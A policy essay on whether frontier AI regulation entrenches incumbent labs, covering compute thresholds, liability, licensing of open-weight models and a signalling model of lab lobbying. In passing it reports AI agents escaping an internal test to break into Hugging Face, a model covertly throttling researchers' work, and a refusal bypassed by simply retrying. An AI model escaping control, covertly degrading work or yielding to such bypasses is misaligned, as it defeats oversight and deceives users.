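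McCandlish now says that a 10^26 threshold on its own misses some capable models. 凤凰网 reported that he also said Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53. He said the 10^25 threshold Anthropic has proposed since June may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That would follow if the belief is correct, but labs generally keep their training compute secret, so no one, including Anthropic, can compare them properly.

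McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the law. But California might have received no report even with a threshold of 10^25, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most kinds of incident require death, injury or at least $1 billion in damage, and the kind that covers a model deceiving its developer excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test and injured nobody.

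In October 2026, Sacks warned that an Anthropic-written bill with the lower threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about compute, because more companies will be able to afford that many operations as chips get cheaper. Ball makes the same objection to any fixed threshold. But the June framework also has a size test, which most of Silicon Valley wouldn't meet.

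As chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers ordinary models from companies that nobody meant to regulate. Better training methods also let dangerous models stay below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this second problem in 2023, when they wrote that the definition of frontier AI should consider more than compute, because good data and new algorithms can also produce leading models.

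Legislators can address the limits of a compute threshold in several ways. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. This allows the law to cover efficient models but gives officials more discretion. California instead told its Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would still have to adopt any changes. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, which would cover everything an efficient large lab makes, including models it uses only internally.

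### Liability

Supporters of liability can argue that it entrenches incumbents least, because a company pays according to the harm it causes. If each dollar of AI sales leads to an average of one cent in damages, a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue pays $500 million a year and a startup with $50 million pays $500,000, or 1% of revenue in each case. Neither needs permission to release a model, and no agency decides which of them may compete. Courts judge the companies' conduct after the fact, using standards that the industry didn't write.

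This proportion doesn't hold for very large harms. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harms that would exceed its assets. If an AI model causes $10 billion in damage, a startup worth $100 million goes bankrupt having paid at most 1% of it, while a large lab may have to pay for all of it. Liability then favours small firms instead of entrenching incumbents, but at the expense of whoever the small firms injure. That is a bad outcome if a small firm can build a dangerous model.

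Governments can respond by requiring insurance, as they do for drivers, but this gives large firms an advantage again. Suppose every frontier developer must carry $1 billion of cover, and a startup has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing that much harm. A fair premium would be $1 million. Because insurers have almost no history of AI disasters to go on, they might charge $5 million, which is 10% of the startup's revenue. Even if the large lab is fifty times as likely to cause such harm and pays fifty times as much, its premium is only 0.5% of its revenue. It may also be rich enough to insure itself.

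Defending a lawsuit costs money even if the company wins. A complicated case about why a model misbehaved might require the same experts and the same months in court whoever the defendant is. Liability therefore has fixed costs too, but only companies that are sued bear this one.

The EU is about to test a broad version of liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. Small makers aren't exempt, but free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is. The directive gives small software firms some help by letting a larger manufacturer that builds their software into its own product agree by contract not to recover the damages from them.

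The American state laws add little liability of this kind. Illinois and New York expressly bar private citizens from suing under their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California has no express bar, but it also leaves fines to its attorney general, and it lets whistleblowers sue if their employer retaliates. These laws don't stop an injured person from bringing an ordinary negligence claim.

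### Government-authorised private evaluators

Private evaluators offer a way to regulate without a single powerful agency. Under Ball's voluntary scheme, the government could authorise as many private bodies as it liked, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Certified developers would gain protection from some injury claims, but they would still be liable under civil rights and consumer protection law. Ball joined OpenAI after publishing the proposal, according to the list of contributors to *Trust but Verify*.

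No company could be shut out of the market under this scheme, because one that does not join remains under ordinary law. Competition between evaluators might also make evaluation cheap for small developers. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient evaluator. Ball includes safeguards against this, but their effectiveness would depend largely on the government's willingness to withdraw a lenient evaluator's authorisation.

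But the liability protection is worth far more to a large lab. Suppose certification costs $2 million and the protection saves each developer 0.5% of its revenue. A lab with $50 billion in revenue would save $250 million, so it would sign up. A startup with $50 million would save only $250,000, so it would stay out. A hospital comparing the two would then see that only the large lab is certified. A voluntary scheme could therefore create some of the advantage it was meant to avoid, unless the evaluators charge small developers much less.

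Amodei wants testing to be compulsory but would accept either a government agency or authorised private organisations as the testers. Using several private testers would reduce the risk that one agency's backlog or politics delays a release, but a test would still cost a small company as much as a large one.

### The instruments compared

The last column of the table is a judgement about typical versions of each instrument, and how a rule is drafted can change it. A licence that officials must grant or refuse within 30 days might hurt newcomers less than an audit that only three organisations in the country can perform.

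| Instrument | Does the cost grow with the firm? | When it acts | Officials' discretion | Who writes the standards | Who is exempt | Risk of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Mostly fixed, plus the wait | Before release, perhaps before training | High | Regulator, with industry and outside experts | Whoever falls outside the definition of frontier AI | High |
| Mandatory testing with a power to block (Anthropic's framework) | Tests mostly fixed; fines grow with revenue | Before release, and afterwards if officials reverse it | Moderate, if limited to named dangers | Government and industry | Developers below the compute line or the size test | Moderate, mainly for well-funded challengers |
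| Annual audit (Illinois SB 315) | Audit mostly fixed; fees proportional | After release, once a year | Low | Legislature in outline, developer in detail | Developers below $500 million or 10^26 | Low to moderate, depending on the supply of auditors |
| Transparency law (SB 53, RAISE) | Mostly fixed but small; fines capped | At release and after incidents | Low | Legislature in outline, developer in detail | Small developers from most duties; models below 10^26 | Low |
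| Liability | Damages grow with harm; legal defence partly fixed | After harm | Low; courts decide | Courts and legislatures | Nobody in law; in practice, firms too poor to pay | Low, but higher if insurance is compulsory |
| Voluntary private certification (Ball) | Fee mostly fixed; benefit grows with the firm | Continuing oversight | Moderate, through authorising the private bodies | Competing private bodies | Anyone who stays out | Low to moderate, depending on the fees |

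## Would licensing shut out open-weight and academic models?

Licensing is harder on developers who publish their models' weights than on those who keep them private, because most conditions an official might attach to a licence depend on the developer controlling the model after release. A closed lab runs its model on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch both off, but the order would have changed little if the company had published their weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam,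 2026) concludes that export controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

Open release also changes what a safety test has to measure. Closed labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check how people use them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters, and can often undo the refusals with a little further training. When V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without further training by trying again.

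A licensing official has to judge an open model by what it can do without safeguards, but can give a closed model credit for the safeguards around it. If two companies build equally capable models, one open and one closed, only the closed one might pass. The official also has reason to be stricter with the open model, because nobody can reverse a mistaken approval. Licensing would therefore favour closed labs even if no official intended it to, though the different treatment reflects a real difference in risk.

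### SB 1047 before and after amendment

Whether a law bans open models, burdens them or spares them can depend on a few words. In April 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A derivative was any copy, modified or not, and any combination of the model with other software. The duty ended at the developer's own machines if "a person" meant the developer, but if it meant anybody, the developer had to be able to switch off copies on strangers' computers. That is impossible, so the clause would in effect have banned open release.

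The AI Alliance, an industry group whose founders include Meta and IBM, read the clause broadly. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes its complaint that developers have no control over a model once others have downloaded it. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the clause covered only models in the developer's possession and promised to make that clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes a redraft that replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, which he thought the bill had meant all along. The version the California Legislature passed in August 2024 covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

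That exempted open models from the shutdown duty, but some critics kept citing it. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, wrote that a "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that the latest version didn't apply to open models that had left the developer's control, and the final text confirms this.

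Responsibility for modified versions was a more lasting problem. The April version of the bill required the original developer to take reasonable steps to stop people from using the model to build a dangerous derivative, however much they changed it. The amendments limited this responsibility by treating anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, as the developer of a new model, with the duties that came with it. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a person who spent less had no obligations, and no agency could lower the $10 million figure.

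This protected people who adapt open models more than it protected the companies that publish them. The original developer still had to test whether modified versions posed an unreasonable risk, so it had to consider what a skilled stranger could do to its weights with several million dollars. In what looks like a drafting mistake, the final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a court might have had to decide who was responsible when someone removed the safeguards for less.

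The duty to secure the weights was harder to reconcile with publishing them. The April version required developers to prevent theft, "inadvertent release" and unsafe modification of any model they hadn't certified as safe. Developers could release weights deliberately without breaching the rule on inadvertent release, but nobody can prevent unsafe modification of a model that is free to download. A developer could avoid this duty by certifying that the model had no hazardous capability, even after outside experts had fine-tuned it to bring one out. A strong model might not pass that test, though a weak one could. The final bill required only "reasonable" protections suited to the risk, so the developer of an open model could argue that its protections met the standard.

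Li also objected that the bill would hold a developer liable for misuse it couldn't foresee. The final bill limited liability to mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and harms of similar gravity, and excluded harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere. But it voided any contract that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so a company that gave its weights away couldn't use the licence to pass liability to whoever downloaded them. Closed labs faced the same rule, but they could charge users for the risk and cut off suspicious ones.

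The final bill's one outright ban was on releasing any model, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling one of these extreme harms. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, said compliance would remain a significant burden for open developers because they can't track what others change. Ball called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. Both descriptions seem fair only for models above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so no court ever interpreted it.

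| Provision | SB 1047 in April 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Bans open release, on the broad reading | Spares copies outside the developer's control | Spares: SB 53 requires no shutdown capability |
| Responsibility for modified versions | Burdens, with no limit | Burdens, up to the fine-tuning line | Bans: a draft defence bill would bar derivatives of named Chinese models from Pentagon use |
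| Weight security | Burdens, and could ban release of a model not certified as safe | Burdens | Spares: SB 53 covers the theft of unreleased models |
| Liability for misuse | Burdens | Burdens, for extreme harms | Spares: the EU directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity |
| Power or duty to stop a risky release | Bans the riskiest models | Bans the riskiest models | Anthropic's framework would let officials block a model that fails its tests, open or closed |

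California's later law, SB 53, required much less of open developers. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes a committee amendment under which developers would only have to disclose whether they could still shut a model down.

The 2026 federal review scheme went further and left open models out. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people familiar with the policy who said it would focus on the best closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The scheme is voluntary, but it burdens closed labs and gives their open competitors an advantage, which is the opposite of what critics of licensing fear.

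### Universities

Few universities could reach the thresholds. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, which was large for a university. The table estimates how long different machines would need to reach them, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about 40% of its maximum) and that one training run uses the whole machine.

| Machine | Chips | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
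|---|---|---|---|
| A small university lab (invented) | 32 | 25 years | 250 years |
| Princeton's cluster | 300 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany | about 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |

The exception is a national or European machine like JUPITER, which many projects share. A research consortium that had the whole machine for two weeks could cross the EU's compute threshold. The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a consortium that released its model for general use might lose that exemption. It would have fewer duties under American rules. SB 53 would impose only a small developer's duties, and only if the model passed 10^26 operations, while Anthropic's framework would almost certainly impose none.

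Li conceded that academic models fell below SB 1047's threshold, but warned that universities would cross it if governments gave them the computing power she thinks they need. She described the compute and cost tests as alternatives, but the bill as passed required a model to meet both. A university would therefore have crossed the threshold only by spending more than $100 million on one training run, and with that much money it could probably afford a safety plan.

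Her argument about access is stronger. Universities rarely build large models, so they depend on companies to publish theirs. Students learn by taking these models apart, and some safety research, including work at AISI, requires the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

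Paid access to a closed model is a poor substitute for open weights, because the provider can change or withdraw the model during an experiment. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, reports that Anthropic reversed a change to Fable 5 after AI researchers discovered that it was covertly throttling their work. A licensing law could therefore exempt every university and still harm academic research if it led companies to stop publishing weights. The harm would be smaller if the law stopped only the most capable releases, since researchers can study many questions on older or smaller models, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable ones.

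### The dispute of July 2026

American officials began considering restrictions on Chinese open models that July, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) described Kimi K3 as a rival to the best American models. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks and other critics said such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture.

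The two companies' warnings differed more than the Axios headline implies. Amodei stressed that a developer can't revoke access to weights or update their safeguards after publishing them. OpenAI warned mainly about *distillation*, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. Its spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness".

Within days OpenAI had signed an open letter defending open weights. Willison writes that Microsoft organised the letter, dated 24 July, and that 235 companies signed it. Chow (2026) reports the letter's argument that restrictions could undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems, in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. Google also signed, but Anthropic didn't.

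Amodei explained why in a statement published by Anthropic, saying the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

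Bokhari replies that mandatory testing and a crackdown on distillation could significantly restrict open models without a formal ban. He is probably right about testing if officials can block a release, because an open model can't rely on safeguards to pass the tests. The effect of a crackdown depends on how officials identify distillation. Some advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also restrict models whose developers never copied anyone. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Ball, now at OpenAI, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away Kimi K3's performance.

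Uren also repeats a claim from an anonymous source close to the Trump administration that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies ask the administration to ban open models. If true, this would support the charge of capture against at least one lab or its allies. But the source named no company, so the claim doesn't show whether Anthropic's denial is accurate.

After Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its models, Maxwell Zeff reported in his WIRED newsletter in July that some AI researchers thought Anthropic wanted Washington to ban Chinese open models so that the American businesses using them would have to buy from Anthropic instead. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told Zeff that none of the state bills it had endorsed specifically targeted open models. He said the question was what a model can do,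 not how its developer releases it.

Fernandez's description fits SB 53, which has no special rule for open models and requires nothing that a developer couldn't do after publishing a model's weights, though the law applies based on compute and revenue, which are only rough proxies for capability. His description fits the federal framework that Anthropic proposed in June less well, because a rule that treats open and closed models alike on paper can still stop more open releases than closed ones once officials have the power to block releases.

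The letter's signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. Replit builds its product on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that it would welcome lower prices. Axios (2026) observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. OpenAI and Google are partial exceptions, since both sell mostly closed models. But the letter committed its signatories to very little, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would respond to a particular bill.

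Sacks objects that China would carry on without the same constraints. His objection is stronger for open models, because Americans could download Chinese ones while American developers of open models waited for permission. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten China too.

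China may restrict its own models, since Uren reports that it was considering export controls on them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the United States had not put any of the developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. The draft defence bill would keep Chinese models and their derivatives out of the Pentagon, and a House bill would bar the whole federal government from buying software built on them. Both bills would affect American firms that build on Chinese models and hope to sell to the government.

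### The gap between open and closed models

How much restricting open release could achieve depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent independent figure. It found in October 2026 that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, and AISI both tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which was released in June.

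| Tester | What it measured | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
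| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The CAISI gaps compare GLM-5.2's release date with those of the closed models it matched. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so it concluded that open models were catching up. Epoch's October figure doesn't show the gap continuing to narrow, though the two organisations use different tests. The true gap may also be wider than most of these numbers. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It cautions that the outside services used to run open models for private tests may make them perform worse.

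AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model capable of exploiting them. An American lab that published its strongest model would eliminate that time immediately. Blocking a model that only matched what people can already download from China would improve safety very little. A licence for open release is therefore most useful for models well ahead of existing open ones.

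Researchers now have direct evidence that open models can help attackers. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes in the Firefox browser to build successful attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop attacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. But AISI tested models on simulated networks with no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

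Open models have also helped defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept its data private, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the AI safety organisation SaferAI calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. The closed labs could answer part of Delangue's argument by giving verified defenders access with fewer safeguards, though some defenders would still want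 a model they could run privately.

The competitive value is easier to measure. At list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. The lower prices limit what closed labs can charge for work that doesn't need the best model. If a licensing law removed the cheap alternatives, customers would probably pay more, and the closed labs would gain whether or not they had lobbied for the law.

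There is much less public evidence on biology, where Amodei fears that an attacker could make a virus far faster than anyone could produce a vaccine. A price advantage wouldn't justify even a small added chance of a pandemic. But nobody has measured how much an open model adds to that chance, and Amodei says that testing should determine whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

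*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for "selective openness" instead of either a ban or unrestricted release. One way to do this would be to let a developer publish weights once closed models of similar ability had been in use for, say, six months without serious harm. Open models would then stay about as far behind closed ones as they are now, and universities and small companies would keep most of what they currently use. But no company could publish the weights of a frontier model straight away, so the law would guarantee closed labs a lead that they now have to defend.

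## When does backing a law reveal a lab's motives?

A closed lab that backs limits on open-weight models may fear misuse, or it may want the lead that such limits would guarantee it. Its support helps legislators tell which motive it has only if a lab with the other motive would have kept quiet. Economists call an act a *costly signal* if it reveals a motive because someone without that motive would lose by copying it.

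*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the theory for employers who can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip the education, because getting it would leave them with 0.5 instead of 1. More productive workers get it, because they are left with 1.25. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even though the education hasn't made anyone more productive. If employers required only half a unit, everyone would get it and employers could no longer tell them apart.

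Backing a safety law works as a signal because it costs sincere and cynical labs different amounts. Spence counts psychological costs as well as financial ones, so the amounts can differ even if the law costs both labs the same money. A lab that fears its own technology gets some reassurance in return for what it spends.

Lawmaking differs in two ways from hiring, the setting of Spence's signalling model. Employers eventually find out how productive their workers are and correct their beliefs, but legislators may never learn why a lab backed a bill, so a wrong belief about its motives can last for years. Spence also assumed that job applicants appear too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas labs deal with the same legislators every session and have a reputation to protect.

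*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the theory to AI and describes four kinds of costly signal. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, sink money at the start, take on costs that it will keep paying later, or pay up front for something that earns the money back if it behaves as promised. The brief lists licensing and registration requirements among the sunk costs. That fits a lab already subject to such a requirement, but one that only endorses a licensing bill has not yet paid to comply and may never have to.

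### A small model

A lab that publicly backs a law gains some reputation at once, worth R. If the law passes, which happens with probability p, the lab gains B from the burdens on its rivals and pays C in compliance, delay and lost sales. A lab that cares only about profit can therefore expect this from backing the law:

R + p(B − C)

A safety-motivated lab also values the reduction in risk at V, so it can expect:

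R + p(B − C + V)

Either lab gets 0 by staying silent, so it backs the law if doing so gets it more than 0. In the table, R is 10 and V is 80, in arbitrary units.

| Law | B | C | p | Profit-seeker gets | Safety-motivated lab gets | What support reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenching | 50 | 20 | 1 | 40 | 120 | Nothing, since both back it |
| Binding | 5 | 60 | 1 | −45 | 35 | The lab cares about safety |
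| Binding but doomed | 5 | 60 | 0.05 | 7.25 | 11.25 | Nothing, since both back it |

Even a lab that didn't care about safety would support the entrenching law, because it is so profitable. The binding law would cost a profit-seeking lab 55 more than it brings in, and the 10 the lab would gain in reputation is too little to make up for that. If sincere labs back a binding law nine times in ten and cynical labs one time in ten, someone who started at even odds on whether a lab is sincere should become 90% confident that it is after seeing it back the law.

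If the same law has only a 5% chance of passing, its expected net cost is 2.75, so the profit-seeker endorses it and keeps most of the reputational gain. It would endorse the law at any chance of passing below about 18%. A profit-seeking lab therefore risks little by praising a strict bill that everyone expects to fail.

A lab can give up just as little by backing a bill that is sure to pass. In the model, the law fails unless the lab backs it, but the size of the sacrifice depends on how much the lab's support changes the odds. If the binding law has a 95% chance without the lab and 100% with it, the lab will almost certainly bear the cost anyway, and the profit-seeker is again 7.25 better off endorsing the law than staying silent. Nobody in the Illinois House voted against SB 315, so a lab that endorsed it just before the vote would have risked very little. An endorsement reveals most about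 a lab's motives when the law is costly to the lab, the outcome is uncertain and the lab's support could decide it.

The model also assumes that both labs value trust equally, which may overstate how much backing the law reveals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rival states that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. They find that making a sacrifice up front doesn't help, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does, and so will make the same sacrifice. A lab that plans to cut corners may likewise value legislators' trust more than a careful lab does. If trust is worth 60 to the profit-seeker instead of 10, its net gain from the binding law is 5, so it backs the law too.

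### Private lobbying

A lab can gain reputation by publicly endorsing a law whether or not it wants the law. It gains little or none by lobbying in private, so its private lobbying is a better guide to what it wants. Suppose the binding law has a 50% chance of passing, and quiet lobbying could cut that to 5%. The lobbying would raise the profit-seeker's expected payoff by 24.75, and it could still gain its 10 in reputation by endorsing the bill in public. The same lobbying would lower the safety-motivated lab's expected payoff by 11.25. This is a reason to take seriously the experts who told Wei and colleagues that companies are often much less supportive of regulation in private.

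Outsiders seldom see which companies lobbied for which changes to a rule. The executive order of June 2026 asked companies to submit models for voluntary testing 30 days before release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying shortened it, but the public doesn't know who asked for the change.

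Leaks sometimes help reveal a lab's motives. In October 2026 the press obtained draft bill text that Anthropic had given to a small number of congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things that Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for, even if it would like more. That seems right, but a sincere lab might ask for less because it expects a stronger bill to fail. Suppose a weaker law has B = 5, C = 20, V = 30 and a 60% chance of passing. The safety-motivated lab gets 19 from backing it, more than the 11.25 it would get from backing the doomed strict law. But the profit-seeker now gets 1, so it would back the weaker law too. A sincere lab that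 compromises to get something passed may therefore lose its chance to prove that it is sincere.

We can't learn whether a lab cares about safety from its private support for a law that entrenches incumbents, because labs that care and labs that don't both want that law to pass. A lab may also write its private papers with the public in mind if it expects them to leak.

### Sincere opposition

A safety-motivated lab can oppose a safety law. In the model, it backs the binding law only if it values the reduced risk at more than 45. If it thinks the law would mostly produce paperwork and values the benefit at 20, backing the law leaves it 25 worse off. It might also oppose a law that does some good because it hopes for a better one next year.

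V can be negative, because a federal law that displaces stricter state laws may leave the public less safe than no federal law would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the leaked draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have preempted. He has no lab profits to protect and wants AI developers to do more about safety, so his doubts show that people can reject a safety bill for safety reasons.

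### A law that binds everyone

The cost of the binding law, C, may be far below 60 if the law binds every competitor. Suppose 48 of the 60 comes from losing customers to rivals while the lab's model waits for tests. If the rivals' models have to wait just as long, those customers stay and C falls to 12. The profit-seeker then gains 3 by backing the law, so we can no longer infer a lab's motives from its support.

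This objection seriously weakens the idea that labs can prove their sincerity by backing general laws. A lab reveals more by accepting a burden that its competitors don't share. *Decoding Intentions* gives the example of Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Claude until another company had released something similar. A more recent example is Anthropic's S-1, the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a lab, whatever other labs do, but will accept the rest of its own proposals for slowing frontier development only if they apply across the industry. The commitment to evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the call for industry-wide rules.

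A law that delays every lab equally can still be costly, though, because it postpones their revenue while they keep paying for chips and data centres. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A year's delay could badly hurt a company with commitments that large, even if it lost no customers to competitors. Backing a law that slows every frontier lab could therefore be a costly signal, while backing one that adds the same modest paperwork for all of them probably isn't.

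### Mixed and changing motives

No real company is purely profit-seeking or purely safety-motivated. We can allow for this in the model by multiplying V by a weight between 0 and 1 for how much concern about safety affects the company's decisions. When a lab's support is decisive, it then backs the binding law if the weight is above about 0.56. Such support therefore shows that safety counts for at least that much in the lab's decisions. Support for the entrenching law or the doomed one is consistent with any weight, including 0.

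Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns against equating what a signal means with what its sender intended. The sender may have had no particular intention, and people who assume it did will treat every misleading signal as a deception. If a company's safety researchers, lawyers and sales staff all had a say in a policy statement, there may be no single intention behind it. Rosenstock also points out that signals requiring little sacrifice are easy to send without changing one's behaviour, while those requiring great sacrifice may be incompatible with competitive success. If so, the labs that survive at the frontier will tend to be those that have sent few signals requiring great sacrifice.

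Even an accurate reading of motives can go out of date. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*. In standard signalling models, the sender's character stays fixed, but governments replace staff, and staff change their minds, so an otherwise convincing signal may fail. The same applies to labs, especially when they take on new investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described what looked like an exchange of roles that September. OpenAI limited the release of its Astra model, while Anthropic, whose customers had complained about how often its models refused requests, was trying to relax some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable. Fewer refusals don't necessarily make a model less safe, since models can refuse harmless requests. But anyone who had considered Anthropic the cautious company and OpenAI the commercial one would have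 had to reconsider.

A binding law partly solves this problem, because a lab that backed it can't waive it after changing its mind. Legislators who doubt that a lab's concern will last therefore have a reason to accept its support while they can get it.

### Numbers that outsiders can't see

Nobody outside a lab knows B or C, and even the lab may be guessing. Public evidence about p is better, because anyone can count a bill's sponsors and consider whether the governor or president is likely to sign it.

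Share prices might help to estimate B minus C. If investors thought the rules a lab asks for would cost it more than they brought in, its shares should fall when those rules become more likely. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei shared an essay calling for significant federal rules. This is very weak evidence that investors expect to profit from the rules, because Amodei had been making similar proposals since June and other news may have moved the price. A better test would check whether, when a bill cleared an important vote, Anthropic's shares rose and those of smaller AI companies fell.

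Anthropic's S-1 is evidence for the opposite view. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes its warning that the measures the company advocates "would apply to us" and could slow its growth, in one passage "relative to competitors". A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing, which makes it a more reliable source than a press release. But companies use these warnings to list everything that could go wrong, and the passages Lansing quotes give no amounts. They show only that Anthropic's lawyers thought C might exceed B.

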